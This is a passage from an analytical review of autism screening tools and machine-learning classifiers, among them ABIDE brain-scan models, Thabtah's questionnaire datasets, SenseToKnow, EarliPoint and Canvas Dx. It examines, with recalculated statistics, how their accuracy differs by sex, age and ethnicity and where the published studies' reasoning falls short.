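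Recruitment explains part of the imbalance. *Multisite Autism Spectrum Disorder Classification Using Convolutional Neural Network Classifier* reports that a quarter of the sites excluded females by design. The sample in *A Framework for Comparison and Interpretation of Machine Learning Classifiers* includes 67 people from the University of Utah and 44 from Trinity College Dublin, all male. Researchers then removed many of the remaining females. According to *Network-specific sex differentiation of intrinsic brain function in males with autism*, the original ABIDE I analysis used 763 males and no females. *Atypical Integration of Sensory-to-Transmodal Functional Systems Mediates Symptom Severity in Autism* also restricted its ABIDE I analysis to males because there were so few females.

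ABIDE includes adults, so it has even fewer girls than these totals suggest. *Sex differences in structural organization of motor systems* searched the collection for children aged 7 to 13 with IQs above 70 and found 129 autistic boys and 25 autistic girls. It compared the girls with 25 matched boys and reported sex differences in brain regions that control movement. *Deep learning identifies robust gender differences in functional brain organization* (Supekar, de los Angeles and colleagues, 2022) also reported differences between autistic males and females. Such differences could make a model trained on males less accurate for females, but they don't show that this happens.

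Kanybekova and colleagues trained separate models on males and females and tested each model on both sexes. The models used 19,900 values per person, each measuring how closely activity in two of 200 brain regions rose and fell together. They reported accuracy and F1, a score that combines sensitivity and positive predictive value: F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). The sensitivities below are calculated from accuracy and F1.

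| Trained on | Tested on | F1 | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Males | Males | 0.658 | about 66% |
| Females | Females | 0.422 | about 30% |
| Males | Females | 0.655 | 64% (37 of 58) |
| Females | Males | 0.542 | about 45% |

The model that Kanybekova and colleagues trained on males found almost the same share of autistic females as of autistic males. This is evidence against their conclusion that general brain-scan models are biased towards males. However, the data included only 58 autistic females, and the confidence interval for the share found runs from 51% to 75%, so females could still be at a moderate disadvantage. The researchers did not report results by sex for their general model, which they trained on both sexes.

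The female-trained model did badly, even though its AUC of 0.746 was slightly higher than the male-trained model's 0.730. It ranked females about as well as the male-trained model ranked males, but its cutoff for classifying someone as autistic missed most autistic females, probably because it was trained on so few people. Kanybekova and colleagues suggest that the male-trained model did well because only females with very clear signs had been diagnosed and joined the studies. This is plausible, but it can't be tested on ABIDE, which includes no undiagnosed autistic females.

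They also found that only two of the 100 most informative brain connections were the same for both sexes, and interpret this as evidence of distinct brain signatures. But with 19,900 correlated values and 58 autistic females, the ranking could change greatly from one sample to the next. Comparing the males with equally small random samples of other males would show how much overlap to expect if there were no sex difference. The average differences between autistic and non-autistic people were moderately similar in the two sexes (correlation 0.56).

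### Labels calculated from the answers

Fadi Thabtah created several widely used public datasets from a screening app. *An intelligent Bayesian hybrid approach to help autism diagnosis* explains that anyone could download the app for free. The app uses the AQ-10, a ten-question version of the Autism Spectrum Quotient, for children, adolescents and adults, and a similar questionnaire, the Q-CHAT-10, for toddlers.

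The datasets contain no clinical diagnoses. The app scores each answer as 0 or 1, adds them up and labels the person from the total:

- AQ-10: "autistic traits" if A1 + A2 + … + A10 ≥ 6
- Q-CHAT-10: "autistic traits" if A1 + A2 + … + A10 > 3

Researchers then train models to predict this label from the same ten answers. Saihi and Alshraideh (2021), in *Development of an autism screening classification model for toddlers*, removed the total score from the inputs because the label comes from it, but kept the ten answers that make up the total. On 315 test toddlers, their three models were 96% to 99% accurate. Adding up the ten answers and comparing the total with three would have been 100% accurate. The models had nearly learned to do this, so their accuracy doesn't show whether they could recognise autism.

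Labels of this kind also depend on an adjustable cut-off. UK guidance recommended an AQ-10 cut-off one point too high for about ten years, according to an interview in The Transmitter. Correcting the same error in a dataset would relabel everyone who scored 6, without any change in their behaviour.

A test on diagnosed toddlers shows that the high accuracies are misleading. Sollis, Wall and Washington trained a model on Thabtah's toddler data and tested it on toddlers from Saudi Arabia and Poland (*Evaluating Multicultural Autism Screening for Toddlers Using Machine Learning on the QCHAT-10*). The model had perfect sensitivity and specificity on the Saudi data, where the labels probably also came from questionnaire scores. On the Polish data, where the labels came from clinical diagnoses, its sensitivity was 79% and its specificity was 91%.

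The move to Poland probably explains little of this drop. A model trained and tested on the Polish toddlers also had an AUC of 0.94, and its sensitivity was 87%. So the answers contain useful information about autism, but less than the near-perfect results suggest. The Polish test was also fairly easy because it compared about 135 autistic toddlers with typically developing ones, not with toddlers who had other delays.

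### Age groups in ASD-Bench

*ASD-Bench* (Singh, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 models on 4,068 records from two collections of the app's data, training and testing each model separately for three age groups.

| Age | Records | Best F1 | Best AUC | F1 of tuned logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–11 | 2,514 | 0.915 | 0.963 | 0.874 |
| 12–16 | 818 | 0.837 | 0.900 | 0.798 |
| 17–64 | 736 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

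Singh and colleagues conclude that adolescents are harder to classify than children and recommend separate models for each age group. They suggest that adolescents may have learned to mask social difficulties. But they acknowledge that the labels are questionnaire results, so the benchmark can't show that autism itself is harder to recognise in adolescents.

The lower scores may instead come from inconsistent labels. Logistic regression adds up weighted answers, so it can reproduce a rule such as "six or more" almost perfectly, as it did for adults. Its much lower scores for children and adolescents suggest that the labels in those groups do not follow one rule. The youngest group starts at age one, so it probably includes toddler records, where a total of 4 means "autistic traits", unlike in records for older children. Toddler records would not explain the adolescents' results, but the two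 collections may also have labelled people differently. The models were also trained on less than a third as many adolescents as children.

Question 9 had the greatest influence on the models for children but ranked eighth for adolescents. Singh and colleagues describe it as "I enjoy social chit-chat" in every age group and interpret the change in ranking as a shift in how autism appears. However, the app asks different questions at different ages, so the ranking could have changed because the question did. For toddlers, question 9 is about simple gestures such as waving, and it was also the most influential question in Sollis and colleagues' model of Thabtah's toddler data.

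The perfect adult scores do not show that autism is easier to recognise in adults, for the same reason as in Saihi and Alshraideh's toddler study. Singh and colleagues did not compare sexes or ethnic groups. Only 4.1% of the records came from Black people, so a test set containing a fifth of the data would include about 33 of those records.

### A convenience sample mistaken for a population

The app's data are a convenience sample because they come only from people who chose to use it. They cannot measure incidence, which is the rate of new cases in a defined population over a given period.

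Suppose two communities each have 10,000 toddlers, of whom 300 are autistic. In each community, the parents of 200 autistic toddlers use the app. So do the parents of 100 non-autistic toddlers in the first community and 600 in the second. Autistic toddlers then make up 67% of the first community's records and 25% of the second's, although autism is equally common in both.

In Thabtah's toddler data, 69.1% of the records have the label "autistic traits". *Early Detection of Autism Spectrum Disorder (ASD) in Children using Machine Learning* wrongly concludes from this that about 69.1% of toddlers worldwide are autistic.

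Ramaharsha, Reddy and Ranjan (2026), in *Analysis of Ethnic Disparities in Autism Spectrum Disorder among Toddlers*, draw a similar conclusion about ethnicity from a dataset of 3,648 toddlers with the same questions and background variables as Thabtah's set. They report that ethnicity affects the incidence of autism, with an 81% higher risk for white European toddlers than for Asian toddlers and a 79% lower risk for Middle Eastern toddlers.

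The study's simplest tests found no significant link between ethnicity and the autism label (p = 0.30 for Asian, 0.38 for white European and 0.90 for Middle Eastern toddlers). Ethnic differences appeared only in a logistic regression that adjusted for sex, jaundice at birth and all ten questionnaire answers. Because it adjusts for the answers, the regression tests whether toddlers with the same answers are more likely to have the label in one ethnic group than in another, not whether autism is more common in that group.

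Such a difference could arise because parents in different groups describe the same behaviour differently, or because clinicians diagnose some groups more readily. Ramaharsha and colleagues say that the autism diagnoses came from a separate clinical procedure. If the labels instead came from the total score, as in Thabtah's dataset, ethnicity could add no information once the ten answers were known, and any apparent effect would be an artefact.

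The size of the effect is also uncertain because the paper's figures conflict. The regression coefficient for Middle Eastern toddlers is −1.545, which corresponds to an odds ratio of e^(−1.545) = 0.21, or 79% lower odds, but the paper's table of odds ratios gives 0.57, or 43% lower odds. Both figures compare odds, which differ considerably from risks when a large share of the sample has the label.

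Ramaharsha and colleagues argue that the similar numbers of children from each group show that screening rates are nearly equal. But calculating a screening rate also requires the number of children in each population, which the dataset does not contain. They also cite, in their introduction, US surveillance in which Asian and Pacific Islander children have higher rates of identified autism than white children, the opposite of their result.

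Hata, in *Predicting Autism Screening Outcomes with Machine Learning*, treats the adult version of the data more cautiously. This dataset contains 704 people, but ethnicity is missing for 13% of them and one person's age is recorded as 383. Hata found that background information such as country and family history explained about 31% of the variation in scores, but attributed the differences between countries mainly to who had chosen to take part. Hata warns against using the results to claim that some ethnic or national groups are more likely to be autistic.

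## How do tools that observe the child perform across age, sex and ethnicity?

A tool that records the child's behaviour does not depend on what a parent or teacher notices, which could make it fairer than a questionnaire. But few developers have published results by subgroup. The most detailed results come from SenseToKnow, a tablet app from Duke University, and the largest comparison of age groups comes from EarliPoint, an eye-tracking device.

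### What SenseToKnow measures

Perochon, Di Martino and colleagues (2023), in *Early detection of autism using digital behavioral phenotyping*, tested the app on 475 toddlers aged 17 to 36 months at check-ups in four primary-care clinics. Each toddler sat on a parent's lap about 60 cm from an iPad and watched short films. Two films had a social scene on one side of the screen and a non-social one on the other, and another showed two actors talking from opposite sides. An examiner standing behind the child called their name three times. The child then played a bubble-popping game on the screen. The session took about ten minutes.

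Software located 49 points on the child's face in every video frame and estimated where the head and eyes were pointing. From this and the touchscreen it calculated 23 features:

- Gaze: the share of time spent looking at the social side, how tightly the gaze clustered on particular people or objects, and how well it followed the two speakers.
- Attention: the share of time the child faced the screen, and how often the child blinked.
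- Face and head: how fast the head moved, and how irregular the movements of the head, eyebrows and mouth were.
- Response to name: how often the child turned, and how long it took.
- Touch: bubbles popped per touch, and the accuracy, length and force of the touches.

None of the features captures repetitive behaviour, the other half of the diagnostic criteria.

An algorithm called XGBoost combines the features by building a series of small decision trees. Each tree sorts children using up to three yes-or-no questions in a row, such as whether the child faced the screen for less than a certain share of the time. Each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Perochon and colleagues repeated the training 1,000 times on different random splits of the children, scored each child with models not trained on that child, and averaged the results. Facing the screen and looking at the social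 side influenced the score most, followed by the delay in responding to a name.

### SenseToKnow's results by subgroup

Of the 475 toddlers, 49 were autistic, 98 had a developmental or language delay without autism, and 328 had neither and were counted as neurotypical. The app flagged 88% of the autistic toddlers and classified 81% of the neurotypical ones as not autistic. The subgroup results leave out the 98 toddlers with delays, so they cover only the easier comparison, between autistic and neurotypical toddlers. In a separate analysis comparing autistic toddlers with those who had delays, specificity was about 75%.

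The counts and AUCs below come from Perochon and colleagues, and the 95% confidence intervals are Wilson intervals calculated from the counts.

| Group | AUC | Autistic, flagged | Sensitivity | Neurotypical, cleared | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girls | 0.891 | 10 of 11 | 91% (62–98) | 142 of 170 | 84% (77–88) |
| Boys | 0.896 | 33 of 38 | 87% (73–94) | 123 of 158 | 78% (71–84) |
| White | 0.869 | 19 of 23 | 83% (63–93) | 211 of 255 | 83% (78–87) |
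| Black | 0.812 | 10 of 11 | 91% (62–98) | 15 of 28 | 54% (36–70) |
| Other races | 0.976 | 14 of 15 | 93% (70–99) | 39 of 45 | 87% (74–94) |
| Hispanic | 0.953 | 12 of 13 | 92% (67–99) | 20 of 22 | 91% (72–97) |
| Not Hispanic | 0.878 | 31 of 36 | 86% (71–94) | 245 of 306 | 80% (75–84) |
| 17–18.5 months | 0.945 | 5 of 5 | 100% (57–100) | 125 of 159 | 79% (72–84) |
| 18.5–24 months | 0.895 | 15 of 18 | 83% (61–94) | 72 of 86 | 84% (75–90) |
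| 24–36 months | 0.901 | 23 of 26 | 88% (71–96) | 68 of 83 | 82% (72–89) |

The almost identical AUCs for girls and boys are weak evidence that the app works equally well for both, because only 11 of the girls were autistic, and the app missed one of them. The interval for the difference in sensitivity runs from about 26 percentage points higher in boys to 20 points higher in girls, so the app could be much less sensitive for girls.

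Specificity was measured on far more children, but the article reports their numbers inconsistently. Its sample description lists 170 neurotypical boys and 158 neurotypical girls, while its subgroup results list 158 boys and 170 girls, so the labels on the two rows may be swapped. The 6-point difference in specificity between the sexes is within the range of chance (p = 0.19), whichever sex has the higher figure.

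### More false alarms for Black toddlers

The app wrongly flagged 13 of 28 neurotypical Black toddlers (46%) and 44 of 255 white ones (17%). The gap in specificity is 29 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 12 to 47). Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives p = 0.0008. The table allows 16 comparisons of sensitivity or specificity between groups of the same kind, such as two races or two age bands, and a Bonferroni correction for all 16 raises p to about 0.013.

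The app therefore probably produces more false alarms among Black toddlers like these, but the size of the gap is very uncertain. There were only 28 children, and with four fewer false alarms the gap would not have been statistically significant.

Perochon and colleagues describe the AUCs as "largely consistent" across sex, race, ethnicity and age. The AUC was 0.057 lower for Black toddlers than for white toddlers, but the margin of error on that difference is nearly 0.10. As in the chest X-ray study, groups with similar AUCs can still have very different error rates at the threshold in use. The researchers report the lower specificity for Black children and call for larger samples, but they also write that the app performed similarly across race. That is true of its sensitivity, as far as one can tell from 11 autistic Black toddlers, but not of its specificity.

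The raw positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged toddlers who were autistic, was higher for Black toddlers (43%) than for white ones (30%), but only because 28% of the Black toddlers in this analysis were autistic, against 8% of the white ones. When Perochon and colleagues adjusted both groups to a prevalence of 2%, PPV was lower for Black toddlers (4%) than for white ones (9%).

Adjusting for prevalence also weakens one of their main arguments for the app. They compare its overall PPV of 40.6% with 14.6% for the M-CHAT questionnaire in a study of more than 25,000 children in primary care. But 13% of the toddlers in the sample used to calculate the app's PPV were autistic. At a prevalence of 2%, its PPV would be 8.8%.

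Undiagnosed autism could account for some of the false alarms. The study gave a full assessment only to toddlers with a positive M-CHAT or a parent's or doctor's concern, and relied on health records up to age four for the rest. Black children in the United States are often diagnosed after that age, as Yu and colleagues note. But specificity for Black toddlers would match that for white toddlers only if ten of the 28 classed as neurotypical were autistic, all of them among the 13 the app flagged. Late diagnosis is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because ten is almost as many as the 11 with a diagnosis.

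Poor recordings are another possible cause. The app gives each recording a quality score based on how many features it could measure. It wrongly flagged 12 of the 18 neurotypical toddlers with scores below 75%, compared with 51 of the 310 with higher scores. The algorithm treats a missing feature as information, so failing to track a child's face could itself raise the autism score. If the software tracked Black toddlers' faces less reliably, they would get more false alarms. This remains a guess because the article does not report quality scores by race, but the researchers could check it with data they already have. NIMH, the US mental health institute that funds research on the app, says a low quality score may mean a child should take the test again.

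### Age bands

The app identified all five autistic toddlers in the youngest age band, but that result is compatible with a true sensitivity of 57%. Specificity ranged from 79% to 84% across the age bands, a difference chance could easily explain (p = 0.60). These results show no sign of an age gap, but a large gap in sensitivity could easily have gone undetected at 18 months, when routine screening starts.

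The app could also have scored well partly by detecting age rather than autism. The autistic toddlers in the study were on average 24.2 months old and the neurotypical ones 20.4 months. If ages in each group are normally distributed, ranking the toddlers by age alone would give an AUC of about 0.76. A model that relied on age would miss autistic children in the youngest band and wrongly flag many neurotypical children in the oldest. The app did neither. This is reassuring about false alarms, but the evidence on missed cases comes from only five autistic children in the youngest band.

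### SenseToKnow at home

In *Validation of a Mobile App for Remote Autism Screening in Toddlers* (Krishnappa Babu, Di Martino and colleagues, 2024), caregivers ran the app at home on their own iPhones or iPads. Sensitivity was 83% and specificity 93% among 620 toddlers aged 16 to 40 months, 188 of whom were autistic. Accuracy was similar on iPhones and iPads. *Large-scale Validation of a Scalable and Portable Behavioral Digital Screening Tool* (Krishnappa Babu, Di Martino and colleagues, 2024) reported a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 91% among 1,052 toddlers from clinics and homes.

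These samples are large enough to show much more about subgroups than the 2023 study could. The home study alone had 432 non-autistic toddlers. But both abstracts give only overall results. In a summary also titled *Validation of a Mobile App for Remote Autism Screening in Toddlers*, the psychologist Francisco Musich writes that the app performed consistently across ages, genders and racial and ethnic backgrounds, but gives no figures. The 2023 AUCs were also described as consistent. The number of Black toddlers wrongly flagged at home would show whether the earlier gap has persisted.

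### Older children and ADHD

The toddler studies do not establish whether the app detects autism specifically or developmental differences in general. *Digital phenotyping captures autism-associated behaviors in preschool- and school-age autistic children* (Aikat, Carpenter and colleagues, 2026) examined this question in 183 children aged three to eight, of whom 53 had autism only, 48 had ADHD only, 41 had both and 41 had neither. After correction for multiple tests, autism was associated with 21 of the 23 features and ADHD with none. Autistic children with and without ADHD did not differ on any feature.

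Autistic children's gaze followed the speakers less closely than that of children with ADHD, with average correlations of 0.31 and 0.47. This is good evidence that the average differences reflect autism rather than ADHD, but it doesn't show that the app can tell individual children apart. If the scores are normally distributed, a randomly chosen autistic child would have a lower correlation than a randomly chosen child with ADHD about 73% of the time. Aikat and colleagues say they did not design the study to test individual diagnosis.

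The study also shows how much the features change with age. Its regression estimates the effect of autism and of each month of age separately, so dividing one by the other gives the age difference that has the same effect as autism:

| Feature | Difference with autism | Change per month of age | Equivalent age difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head-movement rate in social films | +1.018 | −0.029 | 35 months |
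| Time facing the screen in social films (percentage points) | −9.6 | +0.143 | 67 months |
| Average length of a touch | +1.95 | −0.129 | 15 months |
| Bubbles popped per touch | −0.033 | +0.003 | about 11 months |
| Share of gaze on the social side | −0.044 | 0.000 | none measurable |

Aikat and colleagues call the effects of age small compared with the effects of diagnosis, but they compare the effect of one month of age with the whole effect of autism. On bubble popping, a typical four-year-old may perform like an autistic five-year-old. A model that used such features across this age range without adjusting for age would probably flag too many of the youngest children. The share of gaze on the social side seems much less likely to cause this problem.

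The study included 47 girls and only 11 Black children, six of them autistic. All the sessions were in English, and most caregivers had a university degree. Its main results compare children by diagnosis, not by sex or ethnicity. *Automatic emotion and attention analysis of young children at home*, an earlier iPhone study of 1,756 families, found that automatically measured emotion and attention differed by sex as well as age. These differences are a reason to test diagnostic models for bias, although they do not by themselves make a model biased.

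### How EarliPoint learned what is typical

EarliPoint compares where a child looks with where other children looked at the same moment of a video. In *Development and Replication of Objective Measurements of Social Visual Engagement*, Jones, Klaiman and colleagues (2023) showed toddlers 14 scenes of social interaction, lasting about 12 and a half minutes in all. They then found the moments when most non-autistic toddlers looked at the same spot and most autistic toddlers looked elsewhere. A child's EarliPoint score depends on where the child looks at these moments.

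The non-autistic toddlers who set this standard included 281 white, 21 Black and 5 Asian children. If non-autistic children from some backgrounds look at these scenes differently, the method could misclassify them as autistic. The Hong Kong study found such differences in a storytelling task, but nobody has shown them for these videos.

Jones and colleagues fixed the threshold in this discovery study and tested it on a second group of children. A third study, *Eye-Tracking-Based Measurement of Social Visual Engagement Compared With Expert Clinical Diagnosis* (2023), tested the device at six specialist centres.

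| Study | Children enrolled | Age in months | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 719 | 16–30 | 81.9% | 89.9% |
| Replication | 370 | 16–45 | 80.6% | 82.3% |
| Six centres | 499 | 16–30 | 71.0% | 80.7% |

Part of the early success may come from comparing groups that were easy to tell apart. In the discovery study, autistic toddlers had the language of an average 13-month-old and the other toddlers had that of a 24-month-old, although their real ages differed by less than two months. Age differed more in the replication study, where autistic children averaged 28.1 months and the other children 22.7. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, using age alone to separate those two groups would give an AUC of about 0.76. The main article gives no results by age band.

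### EarliPoint by sex, race and ethnicity

The discovery and replication studies included 112 autistic girls, ten times as many as the SenseToKnow study. Jones and colleagues report no significant difference between boys and girls in sensitivity, specificity or predictive values. They base this on overlapping confidence intervals for the two sexes, which is a poor test because in the replication study, with 42 autistic girls and 144 autistic boys, the intervals would overlap unless sensitivity differed by about 19 percentage points.

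The same article contains an example of how this can mislead. Specificity was 7.6 percentage points lower in the replication study than in the discovery study, and Jones and colleagues say the two studies' results did not differ significantly. The confidence intervals overlap slightly, but a direct test on the approximate counts gives p = 0.01.

Their PPV result also shows that such a comparison can miss large differences. Autism was less common among girls than boys in the replication study, so if sensitivity and specificity were equal, PPV should have been about 71% for girls and 86% for boys. Yet the comparison found no clear difference. The studies make a very large disadvantage for girls unlikely, but they do not establish equal accuracy.

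Jones and colleagues collected race and ethnicity to check whether performance varied, but the main article doesn't report whether it did. The two studies included 105 autistic and 43 non-autistic Black children, and 43 autistic and 36 non-autistic Hispanic children. These groups are several times larger than SenseToKnow's and would give useful estimates, especially of sensitivity.

Of the 475 children with usable eye-tracking data in the six-centre study, 37 were Black, 38 Asian and 68 Hispanic. The study's abstract doesn't report accuracy by sex, race or ethnicity. If autism was as common among the 37 Black children as in the whole study, about 17 of them were autistic. A sensitivity of 71% measured in 17 children would have a 95% confidence interval of about 47% to 87%.

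EarliPoint's accuracy was also much lower for children whose diagnosis the experts found uncertain. The FDA (2025) gives results for all 475 children and for the 335 whose diagnosis the experts were certain of, and subtracting one from the other gives the results for the remaining 140. The device identified 40 of the 71 autistic children with uncertain diagnoses (56%), compared with 78% of those with certain diagnoses. Specificity was 68% for children with uncertain diagnoses and 85% for the others. If clinicians are less certain about girls or about children from some ethnic groups, results that exclude uncertain diagnoses will make the device look better for those groups than it is. The published results do not show which groups the children with uncertain diagnoses came from.

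In the same decision, the FDA stopped restricting the device to specialist developmental centres and allowed qualified clinicians elsewhere to use it. The agency relied on the existing trial data, all of which came from specialist centres.

### The extension to older children

EarliPoint's March 2026 clearance for older children rests on a second trial, with videos suited to their age. The FDA's summary, reproduced by Innolitics, compares the new device's sensitivity of 77.1% in older children with the earlier device's 78.0% in toddlers. The two figures look almost equal, but the first leaves out children with a borderline result and the second counts them. The summary also contains the numbers for a fair comparison:

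| | 16–30 months | 31–95 months |
|---|---|---|
| Borderline result | 28 of 335 (8%) | 108 of 477 (23%) |
| Sensitivity, borderline left out | 117 of 138 (85%) | 155 of 201 (77%) |
| Sensitivity, borderline counted as not flagged | 117 of 150 (78%) | 155 of 244 (64%) |
| Specificity, borderline left out | 142 of 169 (84%) | 132 of 168 (79%) |
| Specificity, borderline counted as not flagged | 158 of 185 (85%) | 197 of 233 (85%) |

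Sensitivity was 14 percentage points lower in older children (95% confidence interval 5 to 23, p = 0.003) when borderline results were counted as not flagged. When children with borderline results were left out, the gap was 8 percentage points and could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

Most of the larger gap comes from borderline results, which EarliPoint gave to 18% of older autistic children and 8% of younger ones. It wrongly gave a negative result to another 19% of older autistic children and 14% of younger ones, a difference that chance could easily produce. Older autistic children are therefore less likely to get a useful result from the device.

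Age may not be the cause, because the two trials used different videos and different children. Both analyses also leave out uncertain diagnoses, which made up 29% of the younger group and 19% of the older one. The older group spans more than five years but is reported as a single result, which could hide a difference between three-year-olds and seven-year-olds.

The FDA's summary gives no results by sex, race or ethnicity for either age band. The regulation for this type of device, which Innolitics also reproduces, requires the maker to report sensitivity, specificity, and positive and negative predictive values, but doesn't mention subgroups.

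### Newer gaze and movement tools

WISE-Screen, a gaze test that uses an ordinary smartphone camera, shows how age and sex can inflate a result. According to Yesil Science's *Smartphones screen children for autism using eye tracking* (2026), the developers tested WISE-Screen on 16 autistic and 19 non-autistic participants aged two and a half to 17. The full model had an AUC of 0.91, but a model that used only background information about the participants reached 0.82. After the researchers removed the effects of age and sex from the gaze data, the AUC was 0.74, with an interval from 0.57 to 0.92. The account gives no separate results by sex or age group, which would be almost meaningless with 35 people.

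*Development and Validation of a Short Version Eye‐Tracking Paradigm* presents a shorter gaze test from Qatar, adapted for Arabic and English speakers. It reports performance comparable to that of Jones and colleagues' test over a wider age range. Separate accuracy figures for each language group are needed to show whether the adaptation worked. There are also no subgroup results to report for CAMI-2DNet, the movement-imitation system that Pappas describes. Results by age are especially important for that system because children get better at copying movements as they grow.

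## How do tools based on questionnaires and health records perform across the same groups?

Questionnaires and health records contain only what adults have noticed, remembered and written down about a child. Cognoa's Canvas Dx uses 64 questions. A parent answers 18 or 21 of them, depending on the child's age, and a health provider answers 13 or 15. Trained analysts answer the rest after watching two short home videos.

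An algorithm made of many small decision trees turns the answers into a score from 1 to 6. The device gives a positive result for scores above an upper threshold, a negative result for scores below a lower threshold, and no result ("indeterminate") for scores in between.

### The Canvas Dx trial

*Evaluation of an artificial intelligence-based medical device for diagnosis of autism* (Megerian, Dey and colleagues, 2022) tested the device on 425 children aged 18 to 72 months at 14 sites in six US states. A parent or health provider was already worried about each child's development. A specialist who did not know the device's result assessed each child, and a second reviewed the case. They disagreed about 21% of the children, and a third specialist decided those cases. The specialists diagnosed 122 children (29%) with autism.

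| Device result | Autistic | Not autistic |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 63 | 15 |
| Negative | 1 | 56 |
| No result | 58 | 232 |

Positive results were correct for 63 of 78 children, a positive predictive value of 80.8%. Negative results were correct for 56 of 57, a negative predictive value of 98.3%. But 68% of the children got no result, including 58 of the 122 autistic children. The device flagged 98% of the autistic children who got a result (its sensitivity in that group), but only 52% of all the autistic children.

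Megerian and colleagues write that sensitivity would fall to 52% and specificity to 18% if the device had to give every child a result. These figures are a worst case because they assume that the device would misclassify every child who got no result, when it would classify some of them correctly.

All 15 children with false positives had another developmental or behavioural condition, and in five of these cases one specialist had judged the child autistic. The device gave no false positives among the 40 children without any such condition, though it gave 26 of them no result.

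### The trial's results by group

The sensitivity and specificity below cover only children who got a positive or negative result. Children of more than one race or ethnicity count in each of their groups.

| Group | Children | No result | PPV | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girls | 154 | 71% | 12 of 20 (60%) | 12 of 13 | 24 of 32 |
| Boys | 271 | 67% | 51 of 58 (88%) | 51 of 51 | 32 of 39 |
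| Under 3 years | 185 | 61% | 41 of 51 (80%) | 41 of 42 | 20 of 30 |
| 3 years and over | 240 | 74% | 22 of 27 (81%) | 22 of 22 | 36 of 41 |
| White, not Hispanic | 259 | 71% | 27 of 37 (73%) | 27 of 28 | 37 of 47 |
| Black | 77 | 65% | 19 of 20 (95%) | 19 of 19 | 7 of 8 |
| Hispanic | 75 | 61% | 14 of 19 (74%) | 14 of 14 | 10 of 15 |
| Asian | 27 | 70% | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 6 of 6 |

Megerian and colleagues report no difference by sex, race, family income or parents' education because the groups' confidence intervals overlapped. As with EarliPoint, checking for overlap can miss real differences. The intervals for PPV overlap slightly (36% to 81% for girls and 77% to 95% for boys), but Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.02. This result is only suggestive, because the trial allowed many such comparisons. Cognoa and the FDA had agreed on a minimum PPV of 65% for the whole trial, and the PPV for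 girls fell below it.

Two in five positive results for girls in this trial were wrong. Most of the gap in PPV between girls and boys arose because a smaller share of the girls who got a result were autistic (13 of 45, compared with 51 of 90 boys). Even with the boys' sensitivity and specificity, the girls' PPV would have been about 69%.

The device flagged all 19 autistic Black children and all 14 autistic Hispanic children who got a result, but these groups are so small that the confidence intervals for sensitivity extend down to 82% and 77%. Only eight non-autistic Black children got a result, too few to detect a gap in false alarms like the one in SenseToKnow's data.

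Innolitics' *Cognoa ASD Diagnosis Aid*, which reproduces the FDA's 2021 summary, gives no results by age, sex or race. The trial excluded children with epilepsy, deafness, blindness or known genetic conditions, among others. Families also needed a smartphone and a working command of English at home.

### What withheld results can hide

Withholding results can make a tool look fairer than it is. Suppose autistic girls tend to have subtler signs than autistic boys, so more of their scores fall between the two thresholds. Those girls get no result and are left out of the sensitivity calculation. Sensitivity can then be nearly perfect for both sexes even though the tool identifies a much smaller share of autistic girls than of autistic boys.

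The no-result rates in the trial, 71% for girls and 67% for boys, do not show whether this happened, because most of those children were not autistic. The comparison also needs the number of autistic girls in the trial, which Megerian and colleagues do not report. The table shows what the published counts would mean under three assumptions.

| Autistic girls in the trial, if | Autistic girls flagged | Autistic boys flagged |
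|---|---|---|
| 24 of 122 | 12 of 24 (50%) | 51 of 98 (52%) |
| 30 of 122 | 12 of 30 (40%) | 51 of 92 (55%) |
| 40 of 122 | 12 of 40 (30%) | 51 of 82 (62%) |

In all three cases, sensitivity among children with a result would match the published figures of 92% for girls and 100% for boys. The device could therefore have flagged autistic girls and boys at about the same rate, or flagged autistic boys twice as often as autistic girls.

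The device clearly served the trial's age groups unequally. Salomon, Heinz and colleagues (2025), in *An analysis of the real world performance*, divided the children at age four instead of three. The device gave a result to 38% of the younger children but only 18% of the older ones, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Specificity among children with a result was nearly the same, at 79% and 80%, so reporting accuracy alone would have hidden the difference. Children without a result still need further assessment, so the device spared a smaller share of the older children a wait for a specialist.

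### Canvas Dx in ordinary use

Salomon and colleagues mainly examined the first 254 prescriptions that clinics completed after the device went on sale. About 55% of the children were autistic, and 63% got a positive or negative result. Positive predictive value was 92.4% and negative predictive value was 97.6%.

The diagnoses used to check these results were only partly independent of the device, because the specialists who made them worked from the same questionnaires and videos as the algorithm. Two specialists judged each case and a third settled disagreements, all without knowing the device's result. But if a parent overlooked a sign and the videos didn't show it, the specialists and the device would probably make the same mistake. Kaat and colleagues' Illinois test had a similar weakness.

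The prescribing clinicians' diagnoses would have been a useful check, but Salomon and colleagues report them for only 39 children, all of whom had received no result from the device. The clinicians' diagnoses matched the specialists' for 30 of the 39.

Cognoa runs the specialist panel as part of its monitoring of the device. It also employs two of the paper's four authors, and a third, Dennis Wall, co-founded the company, sits on its board and owns stock. None of this shows that the results are wrong, but the data are not public and no independent group has repeated the analysis on them.

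Salomon and colleagues report accuracy only for children who got a result. But they also report the percentages of autistic and non-autistic children who were girls or under four, so readers can calculate how many in each group got no result.

| | Girls | Boys | Under 4 | 4 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autistic children flagged | 30 of 39 (77%) | 80 of 100 (80%) | 79 of 103 (77%) | 31 of 36 (86%) |
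| Autistic children with no result | 9 (23%) | 19 (19%) | 23 (22%) | 5 (14%) |
| Non-autistic children flagged | 5 of 35 (14%) | 4 of 80 (5%) | 3 of 65 (5%) | 6 of 50 (12%) |
| Non-autistic children with no result | 17 (49%) | 49 (61%) | 34 (52%) | 32 (64%) |
| PPV | 30 of 35 (86%) | 80 of 84 (95%) | 79 of 82 (96%) | 31 of 37 (84%) |

The device flagged similar shares of all autistic girls and boys. This is better evidence than the trial's that it serves girls and boys equally, although the confidence interval for the difference runs from 20 percentage points lower in girls to 11 points higher.

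False positives were again more common among girls. In the combined trial and real-world data, specificity among children with a result was 74% for girls (37 of 50) and 84% for boys (59 of 70), a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.17).

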